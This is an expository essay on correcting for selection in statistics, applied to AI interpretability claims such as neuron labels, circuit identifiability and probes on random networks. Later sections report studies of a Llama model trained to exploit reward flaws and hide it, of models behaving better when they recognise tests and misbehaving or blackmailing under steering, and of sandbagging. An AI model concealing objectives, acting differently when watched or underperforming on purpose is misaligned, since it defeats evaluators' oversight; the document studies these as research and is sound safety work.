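In Rasines and Young's simulation, the adjusted posterior they recommend had steadier coverage across true effects than the ordinary posterior. For the analyst who assumed N(0, 2²), with the runner-up at 3.40 as the threshold, the adjusted posterior gives an interval of roughly −4 to 3, while the ordinary posterior gives 1.14 to 4.65. The adjusted interval almost certainly contains the true effect, but it is only slightly narrower than the prior's interval of −3.9 to 3.9.

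The Bayesian analysis also requires the selection rule. *Robust Bayesian analysis of selection models* (Bayarri and Berger, 1998) treats the case where the analyst can only say that the rule lies between two limits. It finds the range of posterior means or probabilities across all the rules those limits allow. In the earlier example, with a published result of 2.5 and the prior N(0, 1), the posterior peaked at 1.25 if the team had run one test and at 0.14 if it had kept testing until a result exceeded 1.96. If both were possible, the range would have to cover at least 0.14 to 1.25. This method accounts for uncertainty about the selection rule, but a wrong prior for the effect would still distort every number in the range.

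Another approach applies the prior to the losing candidates and leaves the winner's effect unrestricted. Hoff and Tokdar (2025) motivate this approach in *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups*. They prove that an interval with exactly 95% selective coverage for all possible effects must also have 95% coverage conditional on the losing candidates' measurements, and that every interval with this property has infinite expected width. A different formula with the same exact coverage therefore cannot fix the conditional intervals that ran to −13.2 in the running example.

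An analyst who knew the rivals' true effects could condition only on the winner beating the rivals, rather than on the rivals' exact measurements. Hoff and Tokdar instead estimate those effects, using a prior they fit to the rivals' measurements.

They tested this with 50 rivals and a standard error of 1. When the rivals' true effects had a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the running example, selective coverage stayed close to 95% even for a candidate with a true effect of −2, which wins about twice in 100,000 attempts. With a standard deviation of 1.4, coverage was still around 80% for a candidate at −4, which wins fewer than twice in a trillion. Ordinary and Bonferroni intervals were narrower but had low selective coverage for such candidates.

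The shape of the prior still mattered. In a third test, three quarters of the rivals were clustered around 0 and the rest around 3. For candidates with very low true effects, a single normal prior for the rivals gave poorer coverage than a method that estimated the prior's shape from the data. However, an analyst can learn about the rivals from 50 measurements but has only one for the winner.

*Optimal post-selection inference for sparse signals* (Woody, 2018) goes further in separating the coverage guarantee from the prior. Its method estimates the prior, which is the distribution of true effects, from the data and uses it to make the confidence sets as short as possible on average, while requiring the stated coverage after selection at every possible effect. A poor estimate of the prior then makes the sets longer than necessary, but they still cover the true value as often as claimed. The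 method still needs the correct likelihood and a selection rule that the analyst can write down.

### Checking the posterior on fresh data

A team can also test whether its posteriors predict new measurements. The analyst who assumed N(0, 2²) expects the winner to measure 2.90 on fresh prompts, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 + 1) = 1.34, but the fresh result will average 0.72. One retest is weak evidence, because its result will fall outside the analyst's 95% range only about a third of the time.

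Retesting the top 20 features is far more informative. They averaged about 2.7 in the search, so the analyst expects them to average about 2.2 the second time, but they will average about 0.5. If the fresh errors are independent, the analyst's prediction has a standard error of 0.30 and is off by more than five standard errors. If the team had retested features picked at random, the analyst's 95% ranges would have contained about 96% of the new results, and the team would have missed the wrong prior. The team therefore has to check features selected in the same way as those it reports.

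These checks are frequentist. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* recommends comparing the actual data with data simulated from the fitted model, and describes the resulting tail probability as an analogue of a p-value. *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician* explains a posterior in terms of a similar simulation. The analyst lists the possible truths, gives each a prior weight, simulates many data sets from each, and keeps those that match the observed data. The posterior probability of a truth is its share of the weighted matches. Only a Bayesian needs the prior weights, and one way to check them is to compare the stated probabilities with how often the claims turn out to be true.

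Senn doubts that model checking is Bayesian, and mentions that the statistician George Box argued vigorously that it was something different. He adds that frequentists have a related problem, since they too tend to check a model and then proceed as if they had always known it was true. A Bayesian can accept that model checking isn't Bayesian and still use the posterior for everything after the check. But the argument that selection needs no correction then depends on how well selected claims have held up in the past, which a team can't know if it has never retested any of its own.

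The fresh data must also have errors independent of those in the original measurements. If the team writes ten new variations of each of its 40 old templates, the results will share much of the original error, and an inflated effect will appear to replicate.

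## Explanations invented after the data were seen, or that fit equally well

The 1,000-feature team could count its candidates and use their measurements to estimate a prior, but a researcher who studies what makes a neuron fire and then thinks up a description has no list of candidates to correct for and no prior to update. The standard results also fail when several incompatible explanations fit all the evidence, because new prompts of the same kind would support each equally.

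### The cat and car neuron

One neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014, fires for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020 Nick Cammarata and his co-authors presented it as an example of polysemanticity, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Cammarata withdrew this reading in October 2026 in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. According to his account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *I Can See Everything*, he opened a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times, spent a few seconds wondering what one thing they might have in common, and almost instantly saw a V shape. He now calls it a V-shape neuron.

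The new label fits the images, but Cammarata found it by looking for something that would fit them. Images he did not use to find the label are better evidence. The Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These images are fresh tests if Cammarata chose them to check the label and would have reported any failures. If he picked them from a larger collection because they suited the label, that is another round of selection.

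Another of his examples comes closer to a real test. He found a neuron in a language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random characters. The mixture seemed arbitrary to him until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words. He already had the label before he decoded them, and they could easily have contained something else.

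### Counting the same evidence twice

A Bayesian can use the original grid of images as evidence for the pointed-shape label, but only once. Suppose the grid is 50 times as probable if the neuron detects pointed shapes as if it does something else. An analyst who would have given the label a probability of 1 in 1,000 before seeing the grid should now give it odds of 50 to 999, a probability of about 5%.

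Nobody thought of the label before seeing the grid, so an analyst who asks afterwards how plausible it is will probably be influenced by how well it fits. If the analyst answers "about 5%", that figure already includes the evidence from the grid. Treating it as a prior and multiplying the odds by 50 counts that evidence twice and gives a probability of over 70%. An analyst who finds the label obvious in hindsight and starts from even odds gets 98%.

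The remedy is to work out what the prior would have been without the data, which is hard to do honestly after seeing them. A colleague who hasn't seen the grid could rate the label's plausibility alongside several decoys. This gives a prior less contaminated by the data, although whoever wrote the decoys still influences it.

### Leaving room for unlisted explanations

Bayesians can also prepare for new ideas by reserving some probability for explanations that nobody has listed yet. When someone invents one, its prior comes out of the reserve. Suppose the analyst sets aside 20% and divides it equally among all the unlisted explanations that seem about as plausible as the new one. With the same likelihood ratio of 50, the result depends on how many of these there are:

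| Comparable unlisted explanations | Prior for the new label | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1% | 34% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 0.01% | 0.5% |

The analyst has to guess this number, so the reserve prevents overconfidence only if the guess is reasonable. The analyst also cannot update the reserve properly, because nobody can calculate how probable the data are under an unformulated explanation. The posterior probabilities of the listed explanations are therefore reliable only relative to one another.

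A more ambitious proposal assigns a prior to every explanation that can be written in some language. Each additional yes-or-no choice needed to write an explanation halves its prior, and the language's rules ensure that all the priors add up to at most 1. Suppose a label correctly gives whether the neuron fires for each of 20 images. If the responses were coin flips, this exact pattern would have a probability of 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. A "label" that lists the 20 responses takes 20 choices to write, so its low prior cancels the advantage of its perfect fit. If "pointed shapes" takes ten choices, it is still favored over coin flips by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. This method penalizes explanations tailored to the data without requiring a count of the alternatives.

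The penalty depends on the language, though. "Cat or car" is short in a language made of nouns, while "pointed shape" is short in one with words for geometry. When Cammarata is stuck on a neuron, he asks how he would describe it if he couldn't use groups of nouns. This may help find explanations, but an analyst who changes the language this way is again choosing the prior after seeing the images.

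*The trouble with Bayes (draft)*, a forum essay, argues that a Bayesian who thinks up a new model for every problem is as open to suspicion as any frequentist. To avoid this, a Bayesian would need one prior covering every problem, and the essay questions whether anyone could construct it, because true scientific discoveries are so varied and surprising.

Very broad priors can also imply strong beliefs that nobody intended. In a simple version of the essay's example, there are 10,000 equally common types of patient, and the prior treats each type's survival rate as independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Suppose a researcher follows 100 patients, all of different types, and 80 survive. The posterior estimate of overall survival is 50.1%, because under this prior the researcher learns nothing about the other 9,900 types. Giving the overall rate its own prior fixes the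 problem, but only for that one question. The essay's author doubts that anyone could do the same in advance for every question that might come up.

### Forking paths and the undefined family

Frequentists face a similar problem, which Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called the garden of forking paths in 2013. A researcher who runs only one analysis can still have a multiple-comparisons problem, because different data would have led to a different analysis. Cammarata may have considered only one new label for the neuron, but if the images had all shown round objects, he would presumably have proposed "round shapes". The family of comparisons therefore includes every label he would have proposed for some possible grid of images, and nobody can list them all. Conditioning on the selection would require knowing his selection rule, and the information bounds for informal searches would require a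 limit on what he might have reported.

One option is to choose a family of candidates so large that it must include the label. A vocabulary of 5,000 words gives 125 billion three-word phrases. A Bonferroni interval for all of them extends about 7.3 standard errors on each side, compared with 4.06 for 1,000 candidates. A strong enough effect could remain significant after this correction, but few measurements have errors that are reliably normal that far from the centre.

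The correction need not treat all phrases equally. A frequentist can give each phrase a weight w, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and test it at a level of 0.05w. The chance of any false claim is still at most 5%. If shorter phrases get larger weights, the weights resemble the Bayesian prior over a language, and like the prior they must be fixed before anyone sees the data. Badly chosen weights only make real effects harder to detect, and the chance of any false claim stays at most 5%, whereas a badly chosen prior makes the posterior wrong.

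### What a random sample of neurons can show

Cammarata's broader claim is that most neurons have one main meaning. A single famous neuron is weak evidence for this, and a random sample is much better because nobody picks its neurons for being striking. In 2023 his project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. According to the Hindustan Times, he now estimates, using modern AI tools, that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Sampling error gives a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 74%.

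That interval covers only the choice of neurons. For each neuron in the sample, someone still had to invent a label after seeing what made it fire. Suppose this procedure finds a single meaning for every neuron that has one, but also for a fraction f of those that respond to unrelated things. If the true share of single-meaning neurons is s, the procedure will on average report

s + (1 − s)f.

A reported 70% then implies a true share of 70% if f is zero, 50% if f is 40%, and zero if f is 70%. A larger sample would not distinguish these cases. The researchers could estimate f by mixing the top examples from two unrelated neurons and checking how often their procedure still finds a common theme.

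The number of neurons that count as having a single meaning also depends on how loosely one counts things as related. For Qwen3-32B, a larger model, Cammarata's preliminary audit found that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity) have one main function, "often with small related offshoots". For example, he describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". Mowshowitz warns that the earlier 1.7% figure and the 90% figure are not directly comparable. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, also thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

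Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard. They would accept that a neuron represents "blue" if it fires strongly whenever the word appears, stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts when researchers manipulate it. A grid of the images that activate a neuron most strongly can't establish any of this. Every image in the grid may show a pointed object even if most pointed objects leave the neuron inactive.

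*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes a way to test such a label with sets of inputs specified in advance. To find the neurons that respond to a "for loop" in computer code, researchers show the model code containing such loops, code in which the same word has another role, and ordinary code. They then repeat the measurement with a second batch to see how much the readings vary by chance. For the InceptionV1 neuron, the most useful images would be those for which the labels predict different responses, such as pointed objects that are neither cats nor cars, and cars seen from angles that show no point. Even these images might not decide between the rival labels, which have become more similar. The news site Head Topics reports in *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* that Cammarata revised his essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats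 and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

Nanda's main reservation would remain even if every label were correct. He told reporters that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does, but will find it hard to guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and labels for individual neurons don't show what the network does with any pair. The same set of correct labels is therefore compatible with many explanations of the network's behaviour.

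### When an explanation has no unique best answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a framework for deciding when the evidence can single out one explanation. It requires researchers to specify three things:

- a distribution μ of causal questions, such as "does the behaviour appear if we switch off this part?";
- a class E of admissible explanations, each of which gives an answer to every question;
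- an error measure D, which scores each answer against what the network actually does.

The overall error of an explanation e is its average over the questions:

L(e) = E_{q∼μ}[ D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q) ].

The explanation is identifiable if exactly one member of the class has the lowest error, not counting differences the researchers have agreed to ignore.

Consider a network in which either of two parts, A and B, is enough to produce a behaviour. The table shows whether the behaviour appears, according to three explanations and in the network itself:

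| Intervention | Only A produces it | Only B produces it | Either is enough | Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A off | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B off | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both off | No | No | No | No |

If the researchers ask only what happens with no intervention and with both parts off, "only A", "only B" and "either is enough" all fit perfectly. If they give all four questions equal weight, "either is enough" has an error of zero and the other two each have an error of 1/4, so the explanation is identifiable. But if the class admits only explanations with a single part, "only A" and "only B" tie at 1/4. Even the best explanations in that class are wrong on a quarter of the questions, which suggests that the class is too narrow.

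Researchers can easily miss ties like this with the usual test of a circuit, in which they switch off everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. A and B each pass as a circuit when the other is switched off, so a team could find either one, confirm it, and publish it as the mechanism.

*Dead Salmons* calls this overdetermination and considers it the main obstacle for causal methods such as ablation. Probes more often face underspecification, where many predictive rules fit the same records equally well. Restricting the class of explanations helps with underspecification, while overdetermination calls for more discriminating questions.

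In a separate 2025 study, Méloux and colleagues searched toy networks exhaustively. As *Dead Salmons* reports, they found many incompatible explanations, even for networks with random weights. Many circuits remained even when they kept only those that reproduced the behaviour and had no unnecessary parts.

If either of two parts can carry out each step of a ten-step computation, there are 2^10, or 1,024, minimal circuits. Two of these chosen at random typically share about a third of their combined parts. So when two searches on different prompts find different circuits, the cause may be noise or redundancy. Using more prompts would reduce only the noise.

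### Why more of the same data does not help

Suppose two explanations, e₁ and e₂, give the same probability to every data set that the current experiment could produce. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(e₁ | data)/P(e₂ | data) = P(e₁)/P(e₂) × P(data | e₁)/P(data | e₂) = P(e₁)/P(e₂),

because the likelihood ratio is always 1.

For example, suppose a team gives "only A" a prior of 60%, "only B" 30% and "only C" 10%, where C is a third part of the model. The team compares the model's behaviour with no intervention to its behaviour with A and B both off. If the result on each prompt is twice as probable under either of the first two explanations as under "only C", then after 20 prompts the probability of "only C" is about one in 10 million. "Only A" has risen to 67% and "only B" to 33%, and these probabilities will be the same after a million prompts.

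*Dead Salmons* notes that the posterior stays diffuse when explanations are not identifiable. This is a useful warning sign, but it appears only if the prior was diffuse too. A team that began with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of one explanation would still report a posterior of about 99% for it, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence. To prevent that, the team should report the likelihood ratio between the leading explanations alongside the posterior.

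A frequentist can report a confidence set, which contains every explanation that the data do not reject. The data have the same distribution under "only A" and "only B", so a test that rejects "only A" 5% of the time when it is true also rejects it just 5% of the time when "only B" is true. More data would remove "only C", but a set based on likelihoods must include both "only A" and "only B" or neither. The set makes the ambiguity clear, but it leaves out any good reason the team had for favouring A. Neither correcting for the search nor retesting with the same interventions on new prompts changes any of this.

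### Preferring the simpler explanation

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. A Bayesian can do this through the prior, for instance by halving an explanation's probability for every part it includes. A circuit with five parts then has odds of 8 to 1 over one with eight, or 89%, and more data won't change these odds as long as both circuits fit it equally well. Whether the odds are reasonable depends on whether trained networks tend to use the simpler circuit.

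For redundant networks, this preference can favor false explanations. In the example with A and B, the true explanation involves two parts and its rivals involve one each. If those are the only explanations and the team checks only the cases with no intervention and with both parts off, the prior leads to a posterior of 40% each for "only A" and "only B" and 20% for the true explanation.

Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't help us choose between "only A" and "only B". If A and B are exact copies, swapping them leaves the network unchanged but turns one explanation into the other. Any preference based on an explanation's structure, not the names of its parts, must therefore rank the two equally. *Dead Salmons* works through a small example with this kind of symmetry and concludes that simplicity can legitimately narrow the class of explanations but doesn't always leave just one.

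### Asking different questions

New interventions help because they can make the likelihoods differ. Suppose the team in the last example switches off A while leaving B on. The behaviour persists, which rules out "only A" and leaves "only B" at 67% and "either is enough" at 33%. The team then switches off B while leaving A on, and the behaviour persists again, which rules out "only B". The true explanation, "either is enough", is the only one left, although it had the lowest prior of the three and more data of the earlier kind could not have raised its probability.

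Neuroscientists have used this approach on mice. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which activity on both sides of a brain region predicts an upcoming movement. Each side might sustain this activity independently, both might sustain it redundantly, or each might depend on the other. After the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered, but after they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Together, the results suggested that either side can maintain the activity and help restore the other, which recording more undisturbed activity would not have shown.

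A Bayesian can choose the next intervention by calculating which one should reduce uncertainty most. If the behaviour has an 80% chance of disappearing on each prompt under e₁ and a 20% chance under e₂, then eight disappearances in ten independent prompts favour e₁ by 4^6, or 4,096, to 1. But this calculation covers only explanations the team has already thought of.

Some rival explanations may also survive stronger interventions. An interchange intervention, for example, replaces an activation with the value it takes on a different input and tests whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. *Dead Salmons* considers this more discriminating than ablation, but points out that two incompatible explanations could score equally high. If redundant parts of the model take over only in certain contexts, nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them.

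In that case, *Dead Salmons* recommends reporting the whole set of surviving explanations. The team can still make a definite claim about what those explanations share. All 1,024 circuits in the ten-step example carry out the same ten steps but differ in which parts do so. Hu and colleagues cite evidence of a similar pattern in real models, where the algorithm a circuit follows stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes while the components carrying it out changed.

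## How selected explanations have fared when tested

Bayesians and frequentists both need to know how often explanations found by searching a network turn out to be right. A Bayesian would use that rate as a prior for the next explanation, and a frequentist would use it to judge whether a procedure keeps false discoveries as rare as claimed. Evidence can come from null comparisons, in which researchers run the same search on a system that lacks the mechanism they are looking for, or from tests on new data.

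### Sentiment in a network that has learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a null comparison. The researchers gave the language model BERT random weights, so that it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. At each layer, they averaged the activations over each sentence and found the principal components, the directions along which these averages vary most. They then correlated each component with whether the review was positive or negative. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, and a probe on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance.

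The first result should no longer be significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. With 300 sentences, a single correlation is significant if it exceeds 0.113. A search over, say, 600 combinations of layer and component would produce about 30 such correlations by chance, and a Bonferroni correction would raise the cutoff to 0.225. The researchers deliberately omitted the correction and do not expect the correlations to remain significant with it.

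The probe's accuracy is harder to dismiss because it probably isn't luck, but it doesn't show that the network computes sentiment. A BERT with random weights still gives each word its own vector, so the average for a sentence depends on which words it contains. A probe can learn that the vectors for "dull" and "awful" go with negative reviews, and it would do equally well on new reviews.

More data would make this mistake easier to make. A correlation of 0.05 that comes from the words alone would usually go unnoticed in 300 sentences. With 25,000 sentences, the Bonferroni cutoff for 600 comparisons falls to a correlation of 0.025, which this one would almost certainly exceed.

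Bayesians have the same problem. An analyst who tests whether a model's activations carry any information about sentiment will become almost certain that they do, and will be right, even for a random network, because the input words already carry that information. If the analyst never considered this explanation, neither a corrected p-value nor a correct posterior helps.

### Random networks as the standard of comparison

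*Dead Salmons* therefore proposes testing a trained network against random ones. The researchers apply a method to the trained network and record a score T, such as a probe's accuracy. They apply the same method to B random networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least T)/(B + 1).

If the trained network were no different from the B random networks, its score would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 ranks. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100.

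The paper reports three experiments, each with 100 random networks:

| What the probe predicts | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of film reviews (BERT) | Every layer does much better | No layer is distinguishable |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | Accuracy peaks in the middle layers | Only the middle layers do better |
| Location of place names (Pythia-160M) | Word embeddings alone do much better | The final layers do better |

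In the third experiment, the random networks kept the trained word embeddings, which are the vectors that enter the first layer. These alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. The figure was 38% after the random layers and slightly higher after the trained layers. The trained model builds a representation of space, but much of what a probe detects is already in the embeddings.

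Failing this test doesn't show that a network lacks the concept, because the test measures only what training added. Information about parts of speech is available in every layer because the words supply it. The sentiment probes did increasingly well against random networks in later layers.

These experiments test each layer separately, which reintroduces the search problem. BERT has 12 layers, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0042. No layer could reach that with 100 random networks, however well its probe did. The researchers would need at least 239 random networks to test 12 layers, and at least 19,999 to search over 1,000 features.

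A better approach is to repeat the whole search on each random network and compare the top scores. The formula allows this, since T can be the score of whatever explanation the method selects. If training made no difference, the trained network's top score would beat those of all 19 random networks only one time in 20, regardless of how many features each search covered. The search must be automatic enough to repeat, but nobody has to write down the selection rule.

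If the team in the running example had a null system in which ablations produced only noise, the largest of 1,000 measurements would reach 3.62 in about 14% of searches. Repeating the search 100 times on that system would therefore give a p-value of about 0.15. The main difficulty is finding such a system, because a network with random weights produces gibberish and so has no deceptive answers to explain. *Dead Salmons* lists other options, including partially trained networks, networks with only some layers randomised, and shuffled labels, and notes that each answers a different question.

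### Saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and circuits

Researchers have found convincing explanations in random networks since at least 2018. That year, as *Dead Salmons* recounts, Adebayo and colleagues showed that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most, can still look plausible after the network's weights are randomised. Other researchers soon found that probes could recover linguistic information from random embeddings.

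Newer methods have the same weakness. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on random transformers and found apparently interpretable features. That same year, Sutter and colleagues proved that methods for matching a network to a high-level algorithm can, in general, find a match in a random network.

For a Bayesian, results like these lower the likelihood ratio. Suppose 60% of the features from a trained network look interpretable and 50% of those from a random one do. An interpretable-looking feature then favours "the network learned this" over "the method produces this anyway" by only 1.2 to 1. A researcher who has never run the method on a random network doesn't know this ratio and may assume it is large.

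Circuits have had more systematic tests. *Dead Salmons* describes a 2024 method by Claudia Shi and colleagues as the closest existing version of the testing it recommends. They tested six published circuits for whether each preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour depends on it, and whether it contains unnecessary parts. The circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand met these criteria, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

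Méloux and colleagues found that circuits from repeated searches overlapped by 56% on average. If the circuits are the same size, about 72% of the connections in one would also appear in the other. For the circuits that shared under 9%, fewer than 17% would reappear. However, a connection can reappear because both searches make the same error, and a search can miss a real connection because of redundancy.

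### Selective p-values and Bayesian local explanations

Ichiro Takeuchi's group in Japan has developed p-values that account for selection, including selection by neural networks. To derive them, an expert used to have to work out by hand which data sets would have led to the same selection. *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* (Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) automates this step.

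The analyst writes the selection procedure as ordinary code. The program then varies the data along a line through the observed values, with z as the quantity under test. Each comparison in the code, such as which of two numbers is larger, has the same outcome over certain ranges of z. By combining these ranges, the program finds the set Z of all values that would have produced the same selection. The p-value is

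P(|z| ≥ |z_obs| given that z is in Z),

calculated as if there were no effect. When there is none, it falls below 0.05 exactly 5% of the time. The method covers any deterministic procedure that uses only arithmetic and comparisons, although the analyst must know the noise in the data. Attention layers use exponentials, so this version can't handle an ordinary transformer exactly, and no version can handle a researcher who reads texts and thinks of a label.

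The group has also produced selective p-values for saliency maps and for attention maps, which show the parts of an image a model attends to. This framework places the noise in the data, so the p-value concerns the image. It is used to test whether the highlighted region differs from a comparison region by more than noise, given that the network selected it. If a random network happened to highlight a tumour, the p-value could be tiny and valid. It would then be good evidence that the tumour was there, but it would not show that the network had learned to recognise tumours.

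BayesLIME and BayLIME, both from 2021, apply Bayesian statistics to LIME, an older method for explaining a single prediction. LIME makes many small random changes to an input, records the resulting outputs, and fits a linear regression whose coefficients serve as importance scores. Because the changes are random, a second run can give different scores. BayesLIME attaches credible intervals to the scores. BayLIME lets the analyst combine the scores with prior knowledge, which makes repeated explanations more consistent.

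The analyst can easily reduce this uncertainty by trying more changes to the input. The intervals then narrow around the best linear description of the network near that input, even if a linear description is poor. For future work, *Dead Salmons* suggests a more ambitious method that computes a posterior over whole explanations, with a prior that favours, for example, sparse or modular ones.

### Forty-three features for concealment

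An independent researcher searched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in much the same way as in the running example. Other researchers had trained the model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The independent researcher fed the model 3,573 prompts, each paired with one response that concealed this objective and one that confessed it, then compared the average activity of 65,536 sparse autoencoder features between the two kinds of response.

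Forty-three features passed a Bonferroni correction, which required a p-value below about 0.00000076. The smallest p-value listed was around 5 × 10^−30, so that feature would remain significant even after correcting for thousands of times as many tests. However, one of the five features the write-up lists as significant has a p-value of 0.0000045, which misses the cutoff. Only 54 features had p-values below 0.001, fewer than the 66 expected by chance if all 65,536 features were active, so most of the features were probably inactive on these texts.

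When the researcher averaged over whole conversations instead of the final responses, the effect disappeared. The researcher concluded that the difference is confined to the responses. The choice of test may also have contributed, because the write-up describes a paired test, which compares the two responses to each prompt, but the published code runs an unpaired one.

Suppose the two sets of responses differ by 0.2 standard deviations and the response makes up a fifth of each conversation. Averaging over the conversation reduces the difference to 0.04. In a paired test, the shared part of the conversation cancels, and the z-score stays at about 8.5. In an unpaired test, the variation between prompts remains, and if it is as large as the variation between responses, the z-score falls to 2.1, below the Bonferroni cutoff of 4.95. The autoencoder may also fail to capture a signal that averaging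 has weakened. The disappearance therefore means that the finding depends on where one measures, not that the original 43 features were flukes.

A more serious problem is that the features may detect something other than concealment. One of them responds strongly to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model". If the concealing responses contain more of these phrases, the feature will separate the two groups even if it has nothing to do with concealment. The researcher also ran the original Llama model, which had no training in concealment. The feature with the largest listed difference still showed a gap half as large as in the trained model, and another feature, which had not passed the correction, showed a larger gap than in the trained model. A third feature showed almost no gap in the original model, so training probably did create or change something there.

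The researcher correctly calls these results correlations, because nobody ablated or steered the features. The correction excluded sampling error, but testing whether a feature produces concealment requires a different experiment.

### Steering against awareness of being tested

Anthropic intervened on the features in a similar case. Safety tests are less informative if the model behaves well because it recognises them as tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 artificial scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to misbehave. In over 80% of them, the model remarked that it was probably being tested, and it misbehaved in none.

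To test whether the first fact explained the second, Anthropic chose 14 directions that might represent awareness of being tested. Four were features that had become more active on such scenarios during training, and six were features found by ad hoc methods. The last four came from subtracting the model's activations on one sentence from those on another, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario". Anthropic then steered the model away from each direction in turn.

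All 14 interventions reduced the model's remarks about testing. The rate of misaligned actions rose to 8–9% at most, and for most interventions it was either zero or between 1% and 5%. As a control, Anthropic steered along ten random features at the same strength. This reduced the remarks by less, and the model never misbehaved, which is evidence against the idea that strong steering along any feature makes the model misbehave.

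The highest rate, 8–9%, is nevertheless a selected result. It comes from the best of 14 directions, and Anthropic tuned the steering strength to produce large visible effects without making the text incoherent. If every direction had a true rate of 4% and the errors were independent, the highest observed rate among the 14 would reach 8% about half the time. At least one commentator has since taken roughly 8% at face value as the rate of misalignment that steering revealed in the model.

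Ten controls are also few. Even if 26% of random features could make the model misbehave, a sample of ten would miss them all 5% of the time. By the ranking formula, a direction named in advance that has a larger effect than all ten controls has a p-value of 1/11, or 0.09. If all 24 directions were equivalent, the largest effect would belong to one of Anthropic's 14 with a probability of 58%. The number of directions that had any effect is more informative. For example, if seven of the 24 equivalent directions raised the rate, all seven would be among Anthropic's 14 only about 1% of the time.

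The controls also suited some directions better than others. They matched the strength of the ten chosen features, but Anthropic had not standardised the strength of the four directions made from pairs of sentences. A direction made from another pair of sentences, on an unrelated subject, would be a closer control for those four.

A team at the UK's AI Security Institute tried such controls in 2026 on GLM-5, a model with public weights. This account comes from Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, so its details deserve some caution. According to Smith, a control derived from sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf changed the model's blackmail rate about as much as a direction designed to suppress awareness of testing. The model typically resorted to blackmail when steered towards "bottom shelf",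 but when steered towards "top shelf" it never did and frequently remarked on being tested.

This does not refute the Sonnet 4.5 result, because the team used a different model and steered at every layer at once. The team thought that Anthropic's experiments probably do show models behaving differently when tested. But if a contrast between shelves can have this effect, a direction's effect is weak evidence that its label is correct. One commentator on Anthropic's work similarly said that steering that suppresses remarks about testing may also change other traits, such as the model's willingness to say controversial things.

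Anthropic also checked whether the explanation held in other settings. Steering raised the rate of misaligned actions to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and had no effect in scenarios about financial crime. In a test without steering, Anthropic sampled ten responses from an earlier version of the model to each of the original 100 prompts. Among responses that didn't mention testing, the activity of the four features that had grown during training predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly. Anthropic concluded that awareness of testing partly explains the model's good behaviour.

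The evidence from later models is mixed. On Claude Opus 4.5, similar steering reduced remarks about testing but had little effect on misalignment. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a later system card, which reports that one direction increased misaligned behaviour, while the random controls and the other directions had "substantially smaller effects". Random controls seem to change the model's behaviour in some experiments but not in others, so each experiment needs its own controls.

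### When the test has settings of its own

Researchers often check a feature's label by steering, because the label usually comes from a language model that was shown only the texts that activate the feature. Anthropic raised a feature for "transit infrastructure" to five times its maximum activity and asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store. The model's answer was to walk across the bridge, rather than simply to walk.

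Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce this kind of result with public sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1. They extracted features and steered the model with them, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context. They also had difficulty telling apart features with similar themes. They conclude that the method produces compelling demonstrations in selected cases but is often not reliable enough for safety-critical uses.

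This sensitivity lets researchers choose among many versions of the test. If a false label has a 5% chance of passing at any one setting, and the researcher tries five layers with four strengths each, the label has a 64% chance of passing at least once. Results at neighbouring settings are probably correlated, which would lower that figure. A test counts as fresh only if the researcher fixes the settings beforehand or chooses them using different prompts.

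*Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* reports on steering a Llama model that was instructed to underperform. Steering recovered up to about a quarter of the model's true ability. Features related to deception or testing worked only slightly better than unrelated features, and the results were mixed.

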